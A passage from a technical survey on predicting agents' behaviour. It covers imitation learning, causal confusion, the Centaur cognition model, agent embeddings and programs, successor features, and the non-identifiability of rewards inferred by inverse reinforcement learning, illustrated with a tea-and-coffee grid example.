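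In practice, the observer trains two neural networks against each other, an imitator and a *discriminator*. The discriminator estimates whether each pair of a state and an action came from the expert or the imitator. The imitator acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm rewards it for pairs that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The discriminator then trains on the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. The imitator must be able to act in the environment during training, but the method needs no written model of the dynamics and no further contact with the expert. Ho and Ermon found that it did much better than competing methods in simulated physical control tasks.

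The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the method does not recover the expert's reward function, although the discriminator's score looks like one. The score depends on the imitator's current behaviour as well as the expert's. If the imitation becomes perfect, the discriminator can do no better than guess 50% for every pair, and a score that is the same everywhere contains no preference for tea that an observer could use in a new layout.

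Gavenski and colleagues add that adversarial imitators can copy the expert's path too closely, even when the current situation calls for a different one. Their own method learns from recordings of states alone, such as video. The policy proposes an action, a second network predicts the state that would follow, and the policy is adjusted until the prediction matches the expert's next state. The second network learns how the environment works from the policy's own attempts. A short adversarial stage then refines the policy. In five standard test environments, the policy beat rival methods and scored higher than the expert. Outperforming the expert is useful in a robot, but a forecaster who uses such a model to predict the expert's behaviour will predict too few mistakes.

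### Models of whole trajectories

A simple cloned policy sees only the present state. A *sequence model* reads everything so far and predicts what comes next, as a language model does with text:

$$P(\text{trajectory})=\prod_{t}P(s_t\mid\text{history})\;P(a_t\mid\text{history},s_t)$$

The agent's history helps when the present state doesn't explain its behaviour. A tea drinker who has coffee every fourth day seems to choose at random if the observer sees only the current grid, but the past week's choices show a regular pattern. A model that predicts states as well as actions also learns the environment's dynamics, at least near the recorded behaviour.

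*Diffusion models*, which first became popular for generating images, take another approach. In training, a program adds random noise to a recorded sequence of actions, and a neural network learns to identify the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\;E\left[\left\lVert z-z_\theta(x_k,k,s)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z$ is the added noise, $x_k$ is the recorded sequence with noise of level $k$, $s$ is the present state, and $z_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. To act, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible sequence of actions remains. Different starting noise produces different sequences, so the model can sometimes pass the pillar on the left and sometimes on the right, without averaging the two. Some versions also generate the states, and researchers can run such a model in reverse to infer a goal.

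Robotics has largely adopted these methods. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe imitation as the oldest and currently the most popular way to train robots with machine learning. Gammelli and colleagues report a shift towards single models that turn sensor readings directly into actions, including *vision-language-action models*, which also take written instructions. They add that combining these models with conventional planning is often worthwhile. The methods' popularity is some evidence that they work, though it could also reflect how easy they are to train.

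### Do small errors grow?

Cloning's best-known weakness in long tasks is that one wrong step tends to lead to others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the clone's expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

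The square arises because an early error can spoil every later step. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the clone would make 0.1 errors on average if it always stayed on the expert's path. If its first error takes it off that path permanently, it loses about 5 steps on average. In a task of 1,000 steps, it would lose several hundred on average.

In Ross and colleagues' remedy, *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), the clone drives and the observer asks the expert what it should have done in each state it reached. The observer adds these answers to the recordings, trains a new clone on everything, and repeats. The extra loss is then about $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that a single error can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The method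 worked well in two video games, but it requires an expert who will answer questions. Strangers whom a car observes merging on the motorway, for example, are not available to say what they would have done from the hard shoulder.

Foster and colleagues showed that the square is often avoidable without any questions. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the total reward in a run lies between 0 and $R$, then cloning with the log loss satisfies

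$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates, 10,000 runs and $\delta$ at 5%, the clone loses at most 1.4% of $R$, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ grows with the length of the task and so does the loss, but only in proportion.

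The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. Until the clone and the expert first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The clone matches the expert's reward on a run without a disagreement and falls short by at most $R$ on a run with one. Minimising the log loss, summed over complete runs, keeps the chance of any disagreement low. This doesn't contradict the classical result, which takes the error rate per step as given and doesn't use the information in complete runs.

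Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in general under these conditions, even one that can ask the expert questions. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the clone did no worse on longer tasks. The results with language models were less clear.

However, this guarantee depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. If the policy is learned separately for each step, the error can again grow with the square of the number of steps. The same can happen if the expert acts randomly, which is a problem when the experts are people. The guarantee also assumes that the family of policies being considered includes the expert's, although Foster and colleagues have some results for families that do not.

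Cloning is also limited when actions vary continuously, because a clone can never match a steering angle exactly, as it can a chess move. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in such tasks the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour would destabilise the other's system, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. A smooth, deterministic clone that imitates the expert well will therefore make one of the two systems unstable.

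The result also applies to inferring a reward from the same recordings (IRL), unless the learner can practise in the environment. Knowing the dynamics would avoid the problem, at least in principle, and a preference model usually assumes that knowledge from the start. There are also less demanding remedies. Plain cloning works if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their difficult systems, plain cloning built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and one that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. But doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settled down when left alone.

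How much this matters depends on the observer's task. Errors build up when the observer simulates a whole journey in advance or sends a robot to make it, but not when the observer predicts one step, watches what the agent does and then predicts the next. In that case, each prediction starts from the agent's true state.

### When extra information makes a clone worse

A clone can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well because people who are braking usually continue to brake. When this network drives, the light never comes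 on, because the network doesn't brake until it does. The second network has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives better.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to what the clone could see. With or without this addition, the clones predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. But when they took control, those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do well or failed completely. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. It compared a network that saw the car's recent path with one that did not:

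| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Of the two networks, the one that predicted drivers' behaviour more accurately on recordings drove worse on every measure, so choosing between them by that accuracy would have meant choosing the worse driver.

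De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every guess about which inputs matter, or about a billion guesses for 30 inputs. They then test the guesses by intervention. If the expert is available, they ask about the states where the policies disagree most, which they report takes far fewer questions than DAgger. If not, they let the policies act and see which inputs go with high rewards. But both versions use information from outside the recordings, either an expert's answers or a reward signal, which a pure behaviour model was supposed to do without.

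Other papers treat the problem as one of hidden common causes. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the hazard on the road is the hidden cause of both the braking and the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Holidays raise both prices and sales, so a program without data on holidays may infer that high prices attract customers. The paper develops methods for imitating an expert who knows things that the recordings leave out. These methods use the history of each run to recover some of the missing information.

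None of this has solved the problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case has needed either its own fix or laborious questioning of the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. Recent vision-language-action models similarly fail, for the most part, to respond to changes in the wording of their instructions, which one research group attributes to the large amount of visual input.

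Confusing causes with correlates is less of a risk when forecasting behaviour than when training a clone to act. A lit brake light is excellent evidence that the car ahead will still be braking in half a second, even though the light doesn't cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues agree that the confusion does no harm while the correlations hold. The correlations stop holding when the clone takes control, and they may also stop when the context changes.

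### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious model of human behaviour so far. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They wrote out each experiment in plain English, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose, and trained the model to predict only the choices. This is behavioural cloning with the log loss, applied to gambling, memory, learning and many other tasks at once.

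Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on better than the original Llama did. In all but one experiment, it also predicted them better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the task, many of which contain explicit values and learning rules. Centaur still predicted well in harder tests, which gave a familiar task a new cover story (magic carpets in place of spaceships), added a third option to a choice between two, or used a kind of logical reasoning missing from its training data. These results suggest that one behaviour model can cover many contexts without an explicit reward function, because the description of the context is part of its input.

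Critics doubt that Centaur uses the description in that way. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding removed the instructions from some tasks and, in others, replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would have behaved very differently, but Centaur still largely predicted the original participants' choices. Liu and Ding suspect that it relies on regularities in the answers, which would be the same problem as in the brake light example. Such regularities are easy to find, since people often repeat a choice that has just been rewarded, and Centaur can see each participant's earlier choices.

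Their tests don't prove that Centaur ignores instructions. A model that normally uses the instructions might still do well without them, because it can infer a lot about the task from a participant's earlier choices. The test that told Centaur to repeat one answer is stronger evidence, because the instruction conflicted with the earlier pattern of choices and Centaur followed the pattern. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found another failure outside the range of the data. In a short-term memory test, Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, while most people manage about seven.

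## The case for reusable descriptions that are not preferences

Centaur uses the same weights in every experiment, and its only information about a particular participant is the list of choices that person has made so far. It produces no summary of the person that an observer could reuse in a different experiment. A preference model does, but that summary has to be a reward function, and some agents are hard to describe that way.

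Suppose the agent in the grid has no interest in tea or coffee and just walks with its right hand on the wall. When someone moves the barriers, much of its policy table changes. An observer could fit a reward function to its path, but that function would probably predict the wrong path in the next layout, because the agent isn't trying to reach anything. The sentence "it keeps the wall on its right" is shorter than the table, and it predicts the agent's next step in every layout.

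The observer's third option is to store a compact description of the agent that is neither a reward function nor a policy for one context. Researchers have tried a short vector of numbers that steers a neural network, a computer program, and a set of features that many tasks share. Just as a reward function needs a planner to predict behaviour, each of these descriptions needs a mechanism to turn it into a prediction. That mechanism may fail in a new context even if the description still applies.

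### A vector for each agent

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network on the behaviour of many different agents to predict what each would do in a maze where the network had not yet observed it. One part of the network compresses recordings of the agent's earlier runs into a short vector, the *character embedding*. A second part processes the current run so far. A third uses both results and the present state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up with and the places it will visit. The network's weights come to represent what agents do in general, leaving the vector to represent what is particular to this one. For a new agent, the network only has to compute a new vector, without further training.

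In one experiment, the mazes had randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects and planned its route perfectly. The network predicted better than chance even for an agent it had never observed, since any agent of this kind leaves the corners and takes an object if only one is within reach. Its predictions improved as it saw more of the agent's past steps. The network never had to output a reward function, but when Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the vector to two numbers and plotted it for 100 agents, the agents grouped by favourite object. If preferences distinguish the agents, a vector trained only for prediction can end up representing those preferences.

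The description can also represent other things, such as how an agent explores. In a later experiment, the agents were neural networks, and some could see only nearby cells and had no memory. The observing network sorted these agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following the wall on the right and one that followed the wall on the left.

The vector is useful only for agents like those in the training data. In a simpler test with agents that moved at random, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that predictions got worse when the agents came from a different population. A short vector also loses detail. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* that it quickly loses information from the distant past. They added a memory that lets the network look up individual moments from earlier runs. The network then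 predicted agents' preferences better, including when the past runs covered three rooms and the current run covered five. This change brings the method closer to storing behaviour, because it keeps more of the recordings.

### Searching for the description

The Machine Theory of Mind network computes its vector in a single pass. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) describes a method that searches for the vector instead. The researchers first train a diffusion model to generate a sequence of states from a starting state and a description of the task. During this stage they know the descriptions, which are written labels such as "walk" that a language model has converted into vectors. They then freeze the model, show it a few unlabelled demonstrations of a new task, and look for the description under which the frozen model would be most likely to generate them:

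$$\max_{\theta}\sum_i \log G_\theta(\tau_i\mid c_i,s_0)\qquad\text{then}\qquad \tilde c=\arg\max_{c}\sum_j \log G_\theta(\tilde\tau_j\mid c,s_0)$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the generative model with weights $\theta$, $\tau_i$ is a training trajectory with description $c_i$, $\tilde\tau_j$ is a new demonstration and $s_0$ is its starting state. The search starts with a random vector as the network's input and adjusts it by *gradient descent*, the procedure that normally trains a network's weights. Each step changes the vector so that the network gets better at identifying noise added to the demonstrations, while the weights stay fixed.

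The logic resembles inverse planning, except that the generative model replaces the planner. The observer needs a large collection of labelled behaviour, but not the dynamics or a list of possible goals.

The researchers tried the method in five domains. In four, they gave it three to five demonstrations of each new task, and in motion capture they sometimes gave it only two.

The simplest domain was arranging three shapes on a plane. The training data contained only "right of" and "above", each for one pair of shapes, and the new tasks included putting one shape diagonally above another. At the best of several settings, the model produced correct arrangements for such new relations 82% of the time. When the researchers described the new relation in words instead of searching for a vector, accuracy was 20%. Accuracy varied a lot between relations. It was 44% for placing the three shapes on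 a circle, which is far from anything in the training data.

In a navigation task, the training targets were defined by either colour or shape, and the new target was defined by both, such as a red bowl. The model was right 73% of the time from new starting positions. For human movement, the researchers trained the model on 2,210 motion-capture recordings and then showed it jumping jacks, wood-chopping and breaststroke. Five volunteers recognised the intended action in 80% of the movements it generated from new starting poses, against 40% for behaviour cloning and 27% for a model that had learned its own descriptions without labels. However, each new starting pose was the last frame of a demonstration, so the contexts were not very different.

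The results for driving and robotics were weaker. After training on motorways, exits, merges and intersections, the model had to learn roundabouts. Searching for two vectors and adding their effects usually helped, but accuracy on roundabouts was still only 24%, up from 14% with one vector. A competing model that took the demonstrations directly as input rarely crashed, but it never completed the crossing. On a real robot arm, the new task was to push an object across the top of a book. The arm succeeded 55% of the time with the learned description. With the old description for pushing on a table, it succeeded only 15% of the time, often failing because it pushed the book.

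In this method, the generative model stays fixed and the observer has to find a new vector for each new task. This takes little effort as long as the new task lies within what the researchers call the landscape of the training tasks. For tasks outside it, someone has to retrain the model. The model also generates states, not actions, so any system that acts on its output needs a planner. In the driving tests, the planner could try each action in a simulator and reject those that led to a crash.

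It is also unclear what the vectors mean. When the model learned "red bowl" as two vectors, they did not separate cleanly into red and bowl. Used alone, the first sent the agent to the red object 42% of the time and to the bowl 66% of the time, while the second sent it to the red object 48% of the time and to the bowl 56% of the time. A vector that reproduces trips to the tea shop might mean "go to the tea shop", "go to the bottom-right corner" or "prefer tea, within reason". These meanings lead to different behaviour only when the shop moves or the detour gets long, so a few demonstrations in one layout can't show which one the model has learned.

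### Behaviour as a program

A program is easier to read than a vector. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, start from the observation that much everyday behaviour is routine. An observer who knows the routine "wait for the green light, then go" can usually predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing without working out where the pedestrian is heading. Psychologists have some evidence that people see each other this way.

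Their method is called *ROTE* (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables). A language model reads about 20 steps of an agent's behaviour and writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced it. Each program takes what the agent observes and returns an action. It can also keep track of an internal state, such as "currently moving left". ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

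$$P(\lambda\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\lambda)\prod_{t}P(a_t\mid o_t,\lambda),\qquad P(a\mid o,\lambda)=\begin{cases}1-\epsilon & \text{if } a=\lambda(o)\\[2pt] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a program, $h$ is the recorded history, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\epsilon$ is the assumed chance of a deviation. The prior $P(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. With six actions and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, a program gives probability 0.9 to an action it predicted and 0.02 to any other. A step that one program gets right and another gets wrong therefore shifts the odds between them by a factor of 45, but one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. ROTE predicts the action with the most weighted support.

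ROTE uses the same calculation as inverse planning, but with programs in place of goals. It can therefore model agents that don't plan, whereas inverse planning assumes that every agent plans and infers the agent's goal.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on ten agents they wrote for a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks. Seven followed simple routines, such as patrolling the border clockwise, sweeping the grid in a snaking path or visiting the green, blue and purple blocks in turn. The other three used a standard route-finding algorithm, for example to carry a green block to a corner. They did not give ROTE the agents' code.

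They then asked ten people to act out the same ten routines in the grid, and another 25 people to predict what those players would do next. For a more realistic setting they used Partnr, a household simulator in which language models control robots that tidy and clean. Here ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", the robot would use next. The table gives each method's best accuracy with any of three language models:

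| | Scripted agents (next ten steps) | Human players (next ten steps) | Household robots (next tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM (inverse planning with a language model) | 20% | 16% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in all three tests, although in the grid the cloning model had trained on 900 runs by the same ten agents. The comparison with inverse planning is less informative. With two of the three language models, AutoToM, the inverse planning method, scored zero throughout, while random guessing in the grid would score about 17%. It was probably failing to produce usable answers, so its scores are little evidence about whether the agents were planning.

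On average, ROTE predicted the human players about as well as the 25 human predictors did, even though the people had already watched three other runs by the same player. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive routines such as moving up and down, while people were much better at predicting tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. People were also better at predicting one routine, the clockwise patrol. The players were acting out routines on request, so their behaviour was more like a script than people's ordinary behaviour would be.

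In the most relevant test of transfer, Jha and colleagues gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour and then moved the agent to a different grid. ROTE used the same programs and weights to predict the next ten steps. It did better than all the other methods tested, though less well than in the original grid. It didn't have to relearn anything, because "patrol counterclockwise" means the same thing wherever the walls are. However, these agents were short programs, so a correct description existed. The test doesn't show how often a short program could correctly describe a person's behaviour.

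A program that predicts well may still describe the agent poorly. In one example program from Jha and colleagues, the agent interacts with any block it is standing on and otherwise moves in a random open direction. In the household simulator, accuracy fell when they required programs to have a rigid structure of states and transitions, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such goal-directed agents better.

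For the tea drinker, the program "Go right four times, then buy tea" is perfect in the first layout but useless once the barrier goes up. A program that works in both layouts has to measure the distance to each shop, discount the value of each drink and compare the results, so it has to contain those values, 10 and 8. Programs are therefore an alternative to preferences only for agents that follow routines, because a good enough program for any other agent would itself be a preference model, written in Python.

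*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses a language model to write a new agent model for each situation, but every agent model assumes that the agent has goals and pursues them efficiently. The language model selects only which parts to include. For example, it leaves out beliefs when the agent can see everything.

### Successor features

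The third kind of description separates what an agent wants from what its actions lead to, and reuses the second part. As in feature matching, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w$. The *successor features* of an action are the discounted feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

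Let the features in the grid be "buys tea" and "buys coffee". In the first layout, going right to the tea shop has successor features of (0.66, 0), and going up to the coffee shop has (0, 0.73). An agent with weights of 10 for tea and 8 for coffee gets 6.6 from the tea route and 5.8 from the coffee route, so it chooses tea. Another agent, with weights of 5 and 8, gets 3.3 and 5.8, so it chooses coffee. The observer can predict both choices by multiplication, without planning again. But once the barrier goes up, the 0.66 becomes 0.53, and the observer has to recalculate it.

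Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, use this to infer rewards from fewer demonstrations. Their method, *BASIS*, first trains by reinforcement learning on several tasks with the same states and dynamics but different rewards. One network learns the features $\phi$, another learns $\psi$, and each task gets its own weights $w$. The method then watches an expert with unfamiliar preferences. It starts from the average of the earlier weights and adjusts them until the expert's actions are probable under softmax choice with $Q=\psi^\top w$. The expert's policy may differ from any that the method has practised, so it adjusts $\psi$ too, while keeping it consistent with the features:

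$$\psi(s,a)\approx\phi(s,a)+\beta\,\psi(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The result includes a reward function, $\phi^\top w$, so BASIS is partly a preference model. The parts it reuses from earlier tasks are a list of things an agent might care about and a forecast of how the agent's actions affect them.

In one test, BASIS practised picking a single kind of fruit at a time, then watched an expert whose preference was 80% for red fruit, 20% for orange and 0% for green. It predicted the expert's rewards more accurately after 100 demonstrations than its rivals did after 1,000. On a simulated motorway, it needed only one demonstration to do better than they did. When it acted in the fruit task, however, it earned only 25 points to the expert's 40, even after 10,000 demonstrations, though its rivals earned even less.

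Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the method without the practice tasks. In the fruit and motorway tasks, this version matched or beat all three other methods, so some of the advantage comes from successor features rather than past experience. It did poorly on roundabouts, which were harder. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to what the expert will want. For example, an observer that has practised only with fruit has no feature for avoiding wasps.

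Researchers can use the same division to model individual people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a set of features common to all users and a short vector of weights for each user. Most of the model's parameters compute the shared features, so a system only has to learn the short vector for each new user and can do so quickly.

### When the dynamics change

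*Behaviour foundation models* extend this idea by training a network on recordings of an agent exploring an environment without rewards. The network learns a family of policies, one for each vector of weights. According to *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024), a user can then select a policy by giving a reward function, a goal or even a single demonstration. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) explains that if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, only the weights are needed to evaluate it. Otherwise, the model substitutes the closest weighted sum, which can lose detail in the reward. For example, features that record only which quarter of the grid the agent is in can't represent a liking for one particular cell.

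These models normally assume that the dynamics never change. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid whose walls and doors moved between runs. A model trained on one layout found the right route there. A model trained on a mixture of layouts averaged their futures, and its policy was worse than the best policy in every layout, including those it had trained on. Training on many contexts didn't help because the model had no information about which one it was in.

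Bobrin and colleagues added a second network that takes a short recording of movement in the current layout and summarises the dynamics as another vector. The expanded model obtained up to twice as much reward as competing methods and adapted to dynamics it had not trained on. So the observer needs two descriptions, one of the task and one of the surroundings. A preference model has a similar division between rewards and a map, but here a network has learned both parts.

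Training the second network requires recordings from many environments. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, have recordings from only one. They leave the pretrained model alone and change how they choose the vector $z$ that selects a policy:

$$\min_{z}\;\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;E_{s\sim\rho_T}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi_z(\cdot\mid s),\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

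Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of dynamics close to the original, $\rho_T$ describes how often the expert would visit each state under dynamics $T$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the chosen policy $\pi_z$ and the expert's policy $\pi_E$. The method looks for the policy that best imitates the expert under the worst-case dynamics in $\mathcal{T}$. In simulated control tasks with altered dynamics, it did substantially better than the standard way of choosing $z$.

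But $\pi_E$ is the same whatever the dynamics are. The method accounts for the expert ending up in different states, and assumes that it would act in each state as it did before. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot on a slightly more slippery floor, but it is wrong for the tea drinker, who responds to a new barrier by turning round and going for coffee.

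## Does behaviour reveal a preference that transfers?

An observer with the right reward function can predict that the tea drinker will turn round at a new barrier and go for coffee. But the observer has to infer that function from behaviour, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the grid, values of 5.7 for tea and 4.2 for coffee explain the agent's choices in the first layout as well as the true values, 10 and 8, but they give the wrong forecast once the barrier is up. More recordings of the first layout wouldn't help, because both pairs of values predict the same behaviour there.

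Both sides of the debate accept that this ambiguity exists. One side thinks more observations and sensible assumptions can remove it, while the other sees it as a reason to expect inferred rewards to fail in new environments.

### Potential shaping

A general recipe produces reward functions that fit equally well. The observer picks any number $h(s)$ for each state and changes the reward function to

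$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,E[h(s')\mid s,a]-h(s)$$

This change is called *potential shaping*. The agent gains reward for entering a state with a high $h$ and loses reward for leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so the formula multiplies the gain by $\beta$ to make the two cancel exactly. Whatever the agent does from state $s$, its total reward changes by $-h(s)$, so the best action and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

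Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Turning left gives a reward of 1 and leads to a place L, and turning right gives a reward of 0 and leads to a place R. Both places lead to an end state where nothing more happens. The discount factor is 0.9, and the observer sets $h(R)=2$ and $h=0$ everywhere else.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 1 | 1 |
| Turning right | 0 | 1.8 |
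| Leaving R | 0 | −2 |
| Total for going left | 1 | 1 |
| Total for going right | 0 | 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 |
| Total for going right if the turn leads to L | 0 | 1.8 |

Going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0 under both reward functions. With $\sigma$ equal to 1, both imply that the agent goes left 73% of the time, so no number of recordings at this fork can distinguish them. If someone rebuilds the road so that the right turn also leads to L, the agent still goes left 73% of the time. But an observer with the shaped reward expects a right turn to earn the 1.8 without incurring the penalty for leaving R, and so predicts that the agent will go right 69% of the time.

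A more natural example than the shaped reward works the same way. The agent might like turning left, or it might like being at L. A reward of about 1.11 for being at L is worth 1 after a step of discounting, so the two preferences explain the agent's behaviour at the first fork equally well. On the rebuilt road, an agent that likes turning left still does so 73% of the time, while an agent that likes L has no reason to prefer either turn.

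Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recall a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that seems to contradict this example. If the reward may depend on the next state as well as the present state and action, potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any dynamics. With such a reward, the bonus for turning right would fall from 1.8 to 0 at the rebuilt fork, because the turn no longer leads to R. The forecast is wrong because it treats 1.8 as a fixed property of the right turn. But an observer who inferred 1.8 from behaviour doesn't know that it is a bonus for reaching R.

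### Rewards that store a policy

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward function that fits a given softmax policy in one environment. The observer can choose any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function then gives the agent those values and the recorded policy:

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\,E[v(s')\mid s,a]$$

Suppose the agent in the grid has five actions (four steps and a purchase) in each of its 25 cells. Its reward function then has 125 numbers. The five probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 100 independent numbers. The other 25 are the values $v(s)$, one for each cell, and behaviour gives no information about them, even if the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ perfectly.

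The simplest choice is to set every $v(s)$ to zero, which leaves

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The value of a state $s$ for a softmax agent is $\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$. If the reward is $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and all future states have value zero, then $Q$ equals the reward, and the value of $s$ is $\sigma\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\sigma\log 1=0$. So every state has value zero, as assumed. The agent has no reason to care where its actions lead, so it chooses each action with its old probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, whatever the dynamics are.

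In the tea-and-coffee example, this reward function gives −0.40 for setting off towards tea and −1.11 for setting off towards coffee, the logarithms of 67% and 33%. When the barrier goes up, it still implies a 67% chance of setting off towards tea, although the true chance drops to 37%. A planner given this reward function will make the same predictions as the old policy table, even if an observer calls the result a preference model.

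The formula also means that a good fit in a single environment is no evidence that an agent has a preference, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a reward function that fits it. This includes the policy of an agent that follows the wall on its right and occasionally slips, as long as the state records which way the agent is facing.

One remedy is to restrict the reward functions that the observer may consider. If rewards can depend only on the state, the log-policy reward usually doesn't qualify, and a single environment can be enough to find the reward up to a constant. Adversarial IRL, a method based on competing networks, uses this restriction. But the restriction helps only if the agent's reward does depend only on the state. An observer who assumes this at the fork will conclude that the agent likes being at L, even if the agent likes turning left.

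### What one environment can guarantee

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how ambiguous the reward function inferred from behaviour is for an agent that always takes its best action and for two versions of softmax choice. For softmax agents, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order in the original environment.

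An agent's mistakes help an observer infer how strongly it prefers one option to another. If the agent always goes left, the observer learns that left is better but not by how much. If it goes left 73% of the time and $\sigma$ is 1, the observer can calculate that left is better by 1.

The guarantee no longer holds when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change, however small, even in a single state, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well have different best policies under the new dynamics. They measure disagreement between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and after any such change two of these functions can differ by 1, the maximum.

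A tiny change can matter so much because the rewards in their analysis can depend on where an action leads, and can be as large as you like. Suppose turning right leads to L half the time and to R half the time. The agent doesn't care which, and values turning right at 0 and turning left at 1. If the reward for turning right were instead 1,000 when it leads to L and −1,000 when it leads to R, it would still average 0 and fit the behaviour perfectly. But if the chance of reaching L rises from 50% to 51%, that average becomes 20, and an observer using these rewards wrongly predicts that the agent will now go right.

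Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, because the bonuses and charges in potential shaping cancel only for the original one. With a discount factor of 0.3, the shaped reward at the original fork gives 1.8 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.2 for going right, more than the 1 for going left. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor can produce such a disagreement, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

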